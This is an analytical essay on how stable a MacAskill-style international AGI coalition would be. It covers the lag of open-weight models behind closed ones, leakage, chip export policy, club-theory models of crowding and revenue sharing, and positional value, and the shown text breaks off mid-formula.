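Matching an existing AI capability takes less computing than reaching it first. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, needed about a fifth of that and scored some 20 points higher on Epoch's index of general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, came within two points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the computing, though Epoch marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative. Better methods, published research and distillation all contributed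 to these reductions, but how much each contributed is unknown.

MacAskill's plan would have trouble keeping frontier capability from outsiders. Its training threshold of 10^27 FLOP is about 170 times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, so a country could follow the leaders quite closely without breaking the rule.

### How far behind are outsiders?

Even if a coalition withholds its own model weights, it cannot stop outsiders from publishing theirs, and a free model that is nearly as good limits how much membership is worth.

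The gap between the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones is the closest thing to a measure of how long an advantage lasts. It reflects every way outsiders catch up, including their own research.

| Source | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
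| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Another index of general ability | 3.4 months for the best model |

Epoch AI's figure covers models since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. The gap is longer on some tasks. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 separate hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the tasks as closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so it has narrowed.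 AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try hard to get the best performance out of them.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the third estimate, which measures how long ago a closed model reached the level of the current best open one. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model scored 60 on the same date, and nobody knows how long open models will take to reach that score, a problem that affects all such figures.

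The lag may also be longer than it looks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on private ones. If the same correction applied to Epoch's index, four months would become nearly eight.

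AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a range of four to eight months, also from external data.

In a joint British and American test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat every other open-weight model at exploiting software flaws but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This fits AISI's warning that open models might not repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

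Open models are also cheap to run. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's models. AISI estimated that the same attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is less capable. A government that wants a good AI system for its tax office may not care that the system is half a year old.

### Is a lead of a few months enough?

A common reply is that a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI improves very quickly, because the coalition's models would be far ahead when it mattered, even if everyone else caught up later.

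The formula can show when this works. Suppose each model is useful for a fixed time before a better one replaces it, outsiders get an equivalent model after a lag, and they can then use it as well as members do. If the lag is 4 months and the model is useful for 12, outsiders have it for 8 of the 12 months, so γ is two thirds. This counts all catching up as leakage, including catching up through the outsiders' own research. The table gives the largest stable coalition, again with s at 0.4.

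| Lag | Model useful for 12 months | Useful for 6 months | Useful for 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 months | 4 | 11 | No limit |
| 8 months | 11 | No limit | No limit |

The reply is right if the lag stays the same while progress accelerates. A four-month lag can support a coalition of only four members if models stay current for a year, but one of any size if they stay current for four months.

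The lag may change, though. If models last half as long and outsiders also catch up twice as fast, the limit stays the same. It is four members for both a two-month lag with six-month models and a four-month lag with models that last a year. Outsiders might well speed up, because leaked or published models would help their research too. But the coalition would have better AI researchers and more chips, so each month of its lead would add more to the next. The evidence so far is mixed. The hacking gap narrowed during a period of fast progress, yet Kimi K3 still trails by a wide margin after the spring's jump.

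A brief lead could also have permanent effects. If the coalition used it to disarm its rivals or take control of the chip supply, outsiders would get nothing more, even if they were good at copying. This is the military possibility from the first section, and anyone who relies on it to hold the coalition together assumes that members would trust one another with that power.

Limiting outsiders' access to chips can lower γ substantially. In the worst realistic case in the table, where outsiders lag by four months and models last a year, γ is two thirds. If outsiders have only a quarter of the chips they would need to use the model fully, and their benefit shrinks in proportion, γ falls to one sixth and a coalition of any size is stable again. The founders that MacAskill chose for their place in the chip supply may therefore do more to keep the benefit exclusive than secrecy could.

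### More members, more places to steal from

So far we have assumed that leakage does not depend on the size of the coalition, but it probably does. Each member adds officials with clearances, companies with accounts and perhaps a data centre. If each member had an independent 2% chance per year of letting a complete copy of the weights escape, a coalition of nine would have a 17% chance per year of at least one copy escaping.

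Sharing the Manhattan Project with even one close ally led to a leak. Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos as part of the British team and passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. The Soviets still had to build reactors and find uranium, just as someone who stole AI weights would still need chips to run them.

Suppose s is 0.4 and each member adds three percentage points of leakage, so that a coalition of ten leaks 30%. The coalition can then have at most eleven members, whereas without leakage it could have any number. A twelfth member would save 71.5 by leaving and lose only 70.6, so it would leave. If each member adds five points, the limit is eight.

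New members can also reduce leakage, because a state with access to frontier AI has less reason to steal it. The most capable thieves are large states with strong intelligence services, so admitting one could prevent more leakage than it causes. That depends on whether the state stops spying once it joins, and allies sometimes spy on each other.

A member that leaves also knows much more than a state that never joined. Its engineers have trained on the project, and it has seen the plans and perhaps hosted the models. Whether a member stays depends on what it would keep after leaving, so the relevant γ is the one for former members, which may be 0.5 even if γ is 0.1 for everyone else. With s at 0.4, the limit would then be six members, although outsiders in general get little. Outsiders would still want to join, and a government might even join for a year or two to learn and then leave.

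To guard against a departing member taking AI capability with it, the coalition could run the models only in data centres that no single member controls, rotate staff and keep the most valuable methods within a small team. But under MacAskill's plan, the United States would host half of the data centres, so it would take the most with it if it left, and it also has the best alternative to staying.

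## Can the products of advanced AI be kept inside the coalition, and would it want to?

Most governments care less about a frontier model itself than about what it could produce for them, such as new medicines, cheaper goods or a service that does office work. Even a coalition that guarded its model weights perfectly would have to decide who gets these products, and some are much easier to withhold than others.

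| Product | How the coalition could withhold it | How outsiders could get it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific results | Not publish them | Read them once published, or rediscover them |
| Patented drugs and designs | Sue copiers | Ignore the patent, or wait until it expires |
| Manufactured goods | Refuse export licences | Buy through a middleman, or take one apart |
| Hosted AI services | Close the account | Use somebody else's account |
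| Process knowledge | Keep the people who have it | Hire them |

### Science, medicines and know-how

A company can give away scientific results while keeping the means of producing them. In October 2026, OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts online, all written by a model it had not released. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it published the results under an open-source licence but withheld the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Others can therefore build on the proofs but cannot use the model to produce more.

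Publishing also helps the publisher, because more experts look for mistakes than would inside a coalition that kept its science secret. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others the day after the release. Only about 42% of the main results came with a proof that a computer can check. Still, proofs in pure mathematics rarely earn money, so OpenAI gave up little by publishing them. It might have kept the recipe for a better battery secret.

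Patents suit that kind of discovery, but they normally last only 20 years and offer little protection in a country whose courts won't enforce them. India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a year of HIV treatment for $350, when the patented drugs cost more than $10,000 in rich countries. An AGI coalition could expect the same from any large outsider with its own drug industry. A small country without drug factories would have to import its drugs, so the coalition could exclude it more easily.

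Process knowledge is practical skill that nobody has fully written down, such as how to keep the defect rate of a chip factory low. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written descriptions alone, without contact with people who had already built one. A coalition would therefore keep much of its process knowledge without trying. Advanced AI may weaken this protection, because an outsider could ask a capable model for the coaching that a visiting engineer used to give.

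### How little innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that firms capture about 2.2% of the value of the new technology they introduce, based on data on American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices. Innovators captured roughly 7% of the value at first, and their extra profits then eroded by about 20% a year.

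The figure suggests that if an AGI coalition sold its products the way ordinary firms do, buyers would get most of the benefit, including buyers in countries that had never joined. An AGI monopoly could probably charge more than the average American firm, which has competitors. The figure also does not measure how easily a country can be excluded. A country that nobody sells to gets none of the other 98%, however cheap the product has become elsewhere.

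### What happens if outsiders can buy

The following numbers are illustrative, not published. In the earlier model with a fixed benefit v for members, v = 31.5 was just enough to hold ten states together. Suppose v is the value of access to the coalition's models, and the coalition starts selling the same access to outsiders at a price p, with no cost of serving them.

A state that leaves can now buy back what it lost. It still gets the value v = 31.5 but has to pay the price p, so its exclusion cost falls from v to p, for example from 31.5 to 4.

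Members might share the revenue, which gives them another reason to stay. With N states in the world and n members, each member receives p(N − n)/n. A member that left would give up this share and also have to pay the price, a total loss of pN/n. It stays if

pN/n ≥ (n − 1)(n − 3)/2.

The right-hand side is what a member would gain by leaving if access played no part. With ten states and a price of 4, a member of a coalition of five would lose 8 by leaving and gain 4, so it stays. In a coalition of six, it would lose 6.7 and gain 7.5, so it leaves. A coalition of all ten has no outsiders and therefore no revenue, so a member that left would lose only the price of 4 and gain 31.5.

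| Price of access worth 31.5 | Largest stable coalition if companies keep the revenue | If members share the revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 31.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 24 | 9 | 9 |
| 15.75 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 4 |

The last row applies Nordhaus's 2.2% to access worth 31.5. Sharing the revenue adds at most one member, because the revenue per member shrinks as the coalition grows.

A seller that charged outsiders the full 31.5 would lose no members. It risks losing them only if it sells at a discount, but discounts are hard to avoid because the seller doesn't know exactly what access is worth to each government, and governments bargain.

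Selling outsiders an older model weakens the incentive to stay in the coalition less than selling them the current one. Suppose outsiders pay 4 for a version worth 10. Each gains 6, so a state outside the coalition is 25.5 worse off for lack of access instead of 31.5, and nine of the ten states would still stay. The cheap, restricted access that MacAskill describes for outsiders in good standing works this way.

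### Why a refusal is hard to believe

The coalition could promise never to sell to outsiders. Suppose nine states have joined and a tenth is deciding. If it joins, each of the nine gains 8.5, because the total contribution rises. If it stays out, it would pay at most 31.5 for access, which is 3.5 for each member. The nine gain more if it joins than if it buys access, so they have good reason to make the promise.

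But once the tenth state has stayed out, the 8.5 is lost. Refusing to sell then gains the nine nothing, while selling gains each of them up to 3.5. The tenth state can work this out in advance. If it expects to buy access for 4, it gets 109 by staying out and 81.5 by joining. The threat to refuse to sell has the same weakness as the threat to dissolve a treaty when one state leaves.

The coalition would have more reason to keep its word if other states were watching. A discounted sale to one outsider would show every wavering member what it could get by leaving, and the nine might then lose more than the sale brought in. A treaty could also make selling difficult. Under MacAskill's plan, for example, the United States could not approve a sale alone if sales counted as major decisions.

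Companies are under more pressure to sell than governments are. When a company sells access outside the coalition, its shareholders get the revenue. The sale also weakens the coalition, which harms every member state. The company has no reason to weigh that harm. Its government does, but the company can lobby it to allow the sale.

### The American chip decisions

No coalition has faced this choice over AGI, but the United States has faced it over chips. Its chip policy towards China changed four times in nineteen months.

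| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Halts sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export limits |
| July 2025 | Lets Nvidia resume H20 sales |
| December 2025 | Announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricts foreign data centres that rent advanced computing to Chinese companies |

*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes the first reversal, which took three months. This record would give a government reason to doubt any American promise to withhold something permanently.

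Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions the United States set for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Nvidia could ship to China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers for use in the United States, and it could not reduce the supply available to those customers. US laboratories had to test the chips first. The government also charged a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country, so it earned money from every sale it allowed.

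By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 chips of this class for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (Associated Press, 2026) cites these figures from a congressional committee. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military.

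Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months for permission to sell chips to China, arguing that keeping American firms out would help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls, defended the new policy as good for American technology. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that he had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

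Approval did not guarantee sales, however. In July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was restricting imports to encourage Chinese companies to use domestic processors, and about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them in November without explaining why.

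The United States never offered China the chips as a reward for joining anything, so the episode doesn't show whether withholding them would have worked. It does show that a government may license the sale of a technology to a rival even if it sees the technology as a security risk, when the seller lobbies for the sale and the treasury gets a share of the proceeds. It also shows that the rival may not want to buy, which makes withholding the product a weak threat.

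The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chip (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*), so selling it was a smaller concession than it sounds. The United States held back the newest chips, much as a coalition might sell only its older models.

### Cutting off a service by country

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries and use them over the internet. The November rule is aimed at this, and is the closest precedent for a coalition withdrawing an AI service from selected countries.

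A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is roughly the capacity of 760 H200s. A customer counts as based in one of these countries if it or its parent company has its headquarters there, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia counts as Chinese. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to chips that a foreign data centre installed years ago, if the owner starts using them for such customers. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence.

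China promised countermeasures to the rule, which also burdens countries that are not its target. The United States began requiring licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand as well, because the chips might end up in China. American-owned buyers in those countries can qualify for an exception. A coalition that excluded one large state might likewise have to police many smaller ones, giving them a grievance too.

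For Nvidia, the cost depends on whether other customers want the chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. That is several times what Nvidia would have earned from licensed sales to China at the October quarter's rate. The article also reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said total revenue would not be affected because the company has a backlog of orders. Kress had an incentive to reassure investors, but her argument is sound as long as the backlog lasts. Similarly, an AGI coalition whose models are running at full capacity might lose little revenue by excluding outside customers.

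The United States has also abandoned a scheme that looked more like a club. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips and put export controls on some model weights. Industry protested, as did American partners and allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally repealed most of it, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The scheme ended before anyone could see whether the tiers would change countries' behavior. An AGI coalition would need its members to resist similar protests for years.

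### The case for selling

The American government restricts AI sales to China but is trying hard to sell AI to almost everyone else. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) quotes an official who said that American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies". The programme assembles groups of companies that offer complete packages, from chips and data storage to models and applications. In November the department chose 33 groups from 78 applications. According to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, the government helps these groups with marketing but does not give them contracts.

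The US AI exports programme aims to get foreign governments and businesses to choose American technology over Chinese, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*. Chosen companies may also get faster export licences and federal financing. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to use the programme as a tool of statecraft rather than approve deals that companies would have made anyway. An AGI coalition would face the same choice. It could sell only to countries that accepted limits on their own training runs, and so secure limits that it needs. Selling to anyone who could pay would earn money but give countries less reason to join.

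The coalition would have a serious financial reason to sell to outsiders, though. Writing for Forethought, MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and the project's own runs would be even larger. Nine founders would struggle to pay for that alone. Sales to the rest of the world would spread the cost, and serving one more customer costs far less than training the model.

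Selling can also give the coalition influence it would not have if it refused to sell. Suppose a state pays 4 for a service worth 31.5 and rebuilds its tax office around it. If the coalition later cuts it off, the state loses 27.5 plus the cost of returning to its old system, while a state that never bought the service loses nothing. But buyers can foresee this, and the more powerful ones will avoid becoming dependent. Beijing prefers Chinese processors partly because it thinks depending on American ones would be dangerous. Buyers also gain some influence over the seller. MacAskill's list of ways allies could pressure the United States includes threatening to close their markets to AI products.

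Access to good AI gives customers, as well as members, less reason to start a rival project. This argument is strongest for middle-sized countries that mainly want economic benefits. It is weaker for China, which let in fewer American chips than it could have had.

These arguments are all about what the coalition gets from customers, and none of them is an added reason to join. A coalition could reasonably prefer a few committed members and many customers to a large membership.

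### Selling shares instead of access

A proposal called open global investment would do without a coalition of states. One or more companies would build AGI, most likely in the United States, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders out. Some data centres would be in other countries, so the host government would have more to lose by breaking its promise.

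In one version, anyone may buy ordinary shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI may buy the shares with many votes. Each country's holdings might be capped at, say, 20%. Supporters argue that this would spread ownership more widely than an American government project would, since Americans are about 4% of the world's population. They also think this arrangement is more realistic than a new international body, because it relies on property law that investors already trust.

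MacAskill's plan would give shares to countries in good standing, whereas investors under the open model buy them at the market price. If that price already reflects expected profits, the investors get only a normal return. Suppose five outsiders each pay 4 for access, and one of them owns a tenth of the company. It gets back 2 of the total of 20 as profit, but it had to buy its shares first.

Shareholders have no duty to stop training their own models or to pay for safety research. The open model therefore does not have to keep states in a coalition, but it gives up most of the commitments a coalition would require of them. Its supporters concede that owning shares would not persuade rivals to drop their own AGI projects today, though it might make them hurry less. The host could still restrict exports of the most capable systems on security grounds, so a foreign investor might share the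 profits of a system that its own country was not allowed to use.

Foreign shareholdings would give the host government a new means of punishment, because it could freeze the shares. Western governments did something similar in 2022, when they immobilised about $300 billion of Russia's reserves. But foreigners would buy the shares only if they trusted the host not to freeze them, so the threat would drive away the investors the plan depends on.

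## How many members can share limited computing power?

A coalition that keeps its models and products from outsiders still has to divide limited resources among its own members. All members can use the same model weights or new battery design, but they compete for running time on the chips, the electricity that powers them and the time of the project's engineers.

Each member's influence also shrinks as the coalition grows. Under the plan MacAskill wrote for Forethought, major decisions need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so four of the nine can block one. With fifteen founders, blocking one would take six. Any country holding more than 1% of the investment gets a board seat, so the 23% for sale could add up to 22 more governments to the board.

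Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, argued that people can share almost anything, even a pair of shoes, and that what matters is how much each person's enjoyment falls as more people share. Two people who share one haircut a month get half a haircut each. Time on a fully booked data centre is divided in the same way, so each new member leaves less for the others. Any number of members can use a published proof without leaving less of it for the rest.

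### The size that members would choose

In Buchanan's theory, a member wants the club to grow until the saving from splitting the bill one more way equals the nuisance of one more person. In the simplest version, the members split a fixed cost F equally, and each extra member costs every other member an amount k, for example in slower service. With n members, each bears

F/n + k(n − 1).

This is lowest when n is the square root of F/k. With illustrative values of $1,000 billion for F and $10 billion for k, the best size is ten.

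| Members | Share of the fixed cost | Cost of crowding | Total for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $200 billion | $40 billion | $240 billion |
| 10 | $100 billion | $90 billion | $190 billion |
| 20 | $50 billion | $190 billion | $240 billion |

F matches MacAskill's forecast for the largest training run at the end of the decade, but it is far above any training cost a company has disclosed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2024 that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. Newer models have probably cost more.

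If F is $100 billion and k is unchanged, the best coalition size is three, and if F is $10 billion, a country would do best alone. Sharing costs is therefore a weak reason to form a large coalition until training becomes much more expensive. If F were $10 trillion, the best size would be about 32, though MacAskill thinks it might be politically difficult to put even $1 trillion into a single project.

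Nobody has measured k, but the best size changes proportionally less than k does. If k were four times as high, the best size would halve. The cost per member also varies little near the best size, staying within 4% of the minimum with eight to thirteen members.

Coordination also gets harder as membership grows. Silva and Yamaguchi account for this in their model of countries that share research by dividing the pooled research by 1 + a(n − 1), where n is the number of countries and a measures the friction that lack of trust causes with each partner. If a is 0.05, ten countries that each do one unit of research can use 6.9 units instead of ten, and twenty countries can use 10.3 instead of twenty. The total never passes twenty, however many countries join. This friction makes each newcomer less useful but never harmful, so it can't set a best size by itself. The theft risk from extra members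 would push the best size down.

Buchanan limited his theory to people who join for economic reasons and excluded those who join for company. Governments may want an ally in the project for reasons unrelated to computing power, and they might then accept more crowding than is optimal under the formula.

### Why computing power is scarce

Crowding is a problem only if a newcomer's money can't buy more computing power. If chips and electricity were available at a steady price, each new member could pay for what it used, and k would be close to zero.

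Computing power appears to be in short supply. In November 2025 Nvidia forecast record revenue for the following quarter while assuming it would sell no data-centre computing chips to China, so demand elsewhere was strong. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, and SK Hynix, a South Korean company that makes much of it, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its output for 2026. A lack of electricity can delay the use of chips even after they arrive. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in November 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked finished buildings with power.

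Money seems easier to find. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. That is half of F, and it is only one company's programme.

The founding members MacAskill proposes include countries that are part of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea makes most of the world's fast memory, and Japan supplies silicon wafers and specialised chemicals. Having these countries as members could ease the shortage of computing power.

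The quicker way would be for suppliers to serve the project first, or even to sell their best chips only to it. This would move chips from outsiders to members without adding to the world's supply, so the coalition would gain only the chips that outsiders lost.

The slower way is to build more computing power. Under Forethought's proposal, governments would promise to buy a very large number of chips in advance, making it less risky for Nvidia and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC to expand. Governments could also commission power plants, waive environmental rules and clear planning obstacles for data centres. But TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there only in late 2024. Data centres also need chips, memory and electricity together, so extra lithography machines don't help much while memory or electricity is short. And TSMC, which makes Nvidia's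 best chips, is based in Taiwan, not in a founding country.

Even so, a supplier doesn't have to help much to be worth admitting. In the example above, an eleventh member would save each of the ten about $9.1 billion in shared costs and cost each of them $10 billion in crowding. If it also eased the shortage by $1 billion for each of them, they would gain by admitting it.

### Stability when members divide the capability

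A coalition of the size its members want may not be stable. The formula for the largest stable coalition is based on the assumption that any number of members can use the capability without leaving less for the others, so it has to be changed if they must divide part of it.

Let d be the share of the project's benefit that members divide equally, such as running time, and let a = 1 − d be everything else. This remainder consists of safety (s), which outsiders enjoy too, and capability that members share without loss, such as research results. One more unit of effort is then worth a to each of the n members, plus d split among them. That makes 1 + a(n − 1) in total, which is also how many units each member contributes. A member stays if

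½[1 + a(n − 1)]² ≥ s(n − 1)[1 + a(n − 2)] + ½.

This holds for any n if s is at most half of a. A coalition therefore has no size limit as long as the capability that members share without loss is worth at least as much as safety. The table shows the case where safety makes up 40% of the benefit.

| Part of the capability that members must divide | Largest stable coalition |
|---|---|
| None | No limit |
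| One third | No limit |
| Half | 17 |
| Two thirds | 8 |
| All | 3 |

MacAskill's nine founders could hold together as long as they had to divide no more than about 64% of the capability among themselves. A large coalition is possible if governments mainly want discoveries from AGI, because most of that benefit can be shared. Governments that mainly want AGI to staff offices and call centres would compete for most of the benefit. The model assumes members can turn extra effort into extra capability, which they can't fully do when computing power is short.

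### Open and closed doors

The stability test assumes open membership, meaning any state that accepts the terms may join. With closed membership, existing members decide whom to admit, and they may stop admitting states well before the coalition becomes unstable.

In the earlier example, F is $1,000 billion and k is $10 billion. We also assume that access is worth $300 billion to each member and that outsiders get nothing.

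| Members | Gain for each member | Gain for all members together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $110 billion | $1,100 billion |
| 15 | $93 billion | $1,400 billion |
| 27 | $3 billion | $80 billion |
| 28 | −$6 billion | −$160 billion |

A coalition of ten would admit no one else, because each new member reduces the benefit to the existing ones. If five more states joined, they would gain more than the ten lost, but the ten have no reason to admit them without compensation. With open membership, states keep joining until there are 27. That coalition is stable, but crowding leaves its members almost no benefit.

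Control over admission doesn't guarantee a sensible size either. *A "Tragedy of the Clubs"* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2002) models groups that jointly produce and use a good they can keep from outsiders, and shows how social norms can sustain too many members even when everyone acts rationally. An AGI coalition could become too large in this way if it had a norm that any loyal ally deserves a place.

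Members sometimes refuse newcomers even when the shared resource isn't crowded. Bloch (1995), in *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*, studied firms that form associations to cut their costs, for example through joint research, and then compete in the same market. The associations that form are unequal in size and inefficient. The profit formula in Belleflamme (1998), in *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms*, shows why. With ten identical firms, members of an association earn the most when it has eight firms and the other two form a pair. If the eight can't refuse them, the two join because they would earn far more inside, and the original eight then earn less. Bloch (2002), in *Coalitions and Networks in Industrial Organization*, likewise reports that the size of such alliances depends on the membership rule.

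Belleflamme found that when membership is open, identical firms always form a single association, but firms that differ may not. In one of his examples, four firms save 1, 3, 5 and 6 respectively for each member of the association they belong to. The firm that saves least stays out, because joining would cut its own costs by 3 and its rivals' by 14 in total. If the second firm saves 2 instead of 3, some firm always wants to move, so no arrangement is stable. States differ at least as much in how well they could use AGI, so open membership might not bring all of them in.

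Closed membership looks better when outsiders benefit from the agreement. Finus and Rundshagen (2009), in *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, compared six sets of rules for such cases. Agreements were easier to sustain when members could refuse newcomers, because under open membership an agreement isn't stable if an outsider wants to join. They were easier still to sustain when forming a coalition required wider consent. *The Effect of Membership Rules and Voting Schemes* tested this in a climate model of twelve world regions. Closed membership did better than open membership, and unanimous votes did better than majority votes, both for the climate and for welfare.

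*Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* similarly found that when a lot of research leaked to competitors, closed membership led to more concentrated partnerships and more research.

An AGI project would supply both public and exclusive benefits. Restricting membership could protect an agreement whose main product was published safety research. But if the main product was access to models, outsiders would already want to join, and restricting membership would keep the coalition small.

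MacAskill's plan combines the two rules. Any government that accepts the terms can buy in, but only while some of the 23% of equity is left. The plan limits how much is for sale but not the number of members, so a few rich buyers could take all the equity.

### Charging for use

Members who dislike crowding can charge each member for use instead of keeping newcomers out. Buchanan, in *How should Common-Access Facilities be Financed?*, noted that it may cost too much to stop people from using a facility without paying each time. Golf and swimming clubs therefore rely on joining fees and annual dues. An AI provider can charge for use more easily because its software can count every request.

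Suppose ten members share a data centre that can supply 60 units of computing. The first unit is worth almost 10 to a member, and each further unit is worth 1 less. If use is free, every member wants ten units, which is more than the data centre can supply. At a price of 4 per unit, each wants six, which uses exactly the 60 units available. The members pay 240 in fees and split the money equally, so each gets back what it paid and is left with computing worth 42.

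If an eleventh state joins, the price has to rise to about 4.55, and each member uses about 5.5 units. If the newcomer gets an equal share of the fees, the original ten drop to 39.7 each. If the original ten keep all the fees, the newcomer still gains 14.9. The ten end up with 42.1 each, slightly more than before, so they have no reason to turn it away.

However, a newcomer that pays for every unit and gets none of the fees is close to being a customer. Its promise not to train frontier models would make it a member, but the ten could ask a customer for the same promise. The newcomer also has less to lose by leaving than the original ten.

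Fees ration computing by ability to pay as well as by need. A rich member's advertising industry might outbid a poorer member's hospitals. The coalition could instead give each member a fixed allowance to use or sell, so a poorer member would at least be paid for the computing it gave up.

### Different grades of membership

A coalition could also admit more states by giving some of them less computing power. Founders might get guaranteed capacity, while other members used whatever was idle or ran smaller models that need fewer chips. Time zones would help, since Tokyo's offices close at about the time Berlin's open. This limited access would take little capacity from the founders, but a state with access only to spare capacity loses little by leaving, so the offer would hold only states that contributed little.

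Silva and Yamaguchi studied another kind of grading, in which one country, the hub, makes separate research agreements with several others, the spokes. China and the EU have done this with carbon capture research. The spokes avoid most of the friction because each has only one partner. With ten countries and a friction rate of 0.05, a spoke would lose about 5% of its research output and the hub 31%.

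In the three-country model, the hub does better than the spokes if no money changes hands, because it draws on research from both of them. Each country would therefore rather be the hub. In an AGI coalition, the United States would be the obvious candidate. Its allies would then have separate agreements with Washington and none with one another, which would make it harder for them to act together to check American power.

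## How much of the value of advanced AI depends on others not having it?

Crowding gives members one reason to turn newcomers away. They would have another even with unlimited computing power, because some benefits of AGI are worth less to a country once other countries have them too. A good's positional value is the part of its value that comes from having it when others do not, or from having a better version than theirs.

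Much of the value of a weapon depends on rivals not having it. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made older ones obsolete, including Britain's own. The ship was valuable to Britain because Germany had nothing like it. Germany began building similar ships the next year, and Britain had to build more to stay ahead.

Commercial advantages also shrink when competitors get the same AI. Suppose an AI system cuts one steelmaker's costs from $600 to $500 a tonne. While its competitors still pay $600, it can sell just below that price and keep almost $100 a tonne. Once they all have the system, competition pushes the price towards $500 and the customers get the $100. The saving still exists, but countries that export steel now gain much less from it, and countries that import steel gain more.

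A cure for cancer has almost no positional value to a patient, who recovers just the same if people abroad recover too. It may have positional value to the company that sells it. A vaccine against an infectious disease is worth more when other countries have it, because fewer travellers bring the disease in. AGI could produce all of these things, so its positional value depends on what governments want it for.

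### Do states care who gains more?

Scholars of international relations distinguish a state's absolute gain, which is how much better off a deal makes it, from its relative gain, which is how much more it gets than its partner. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states worry about relative gains because no higher authority protects them if a partner turns hostile. A state may therefore refuse a deal that would make it richer if the deal would make its partner richer still. He wrote a state's utility as

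U = V − k(W − V),

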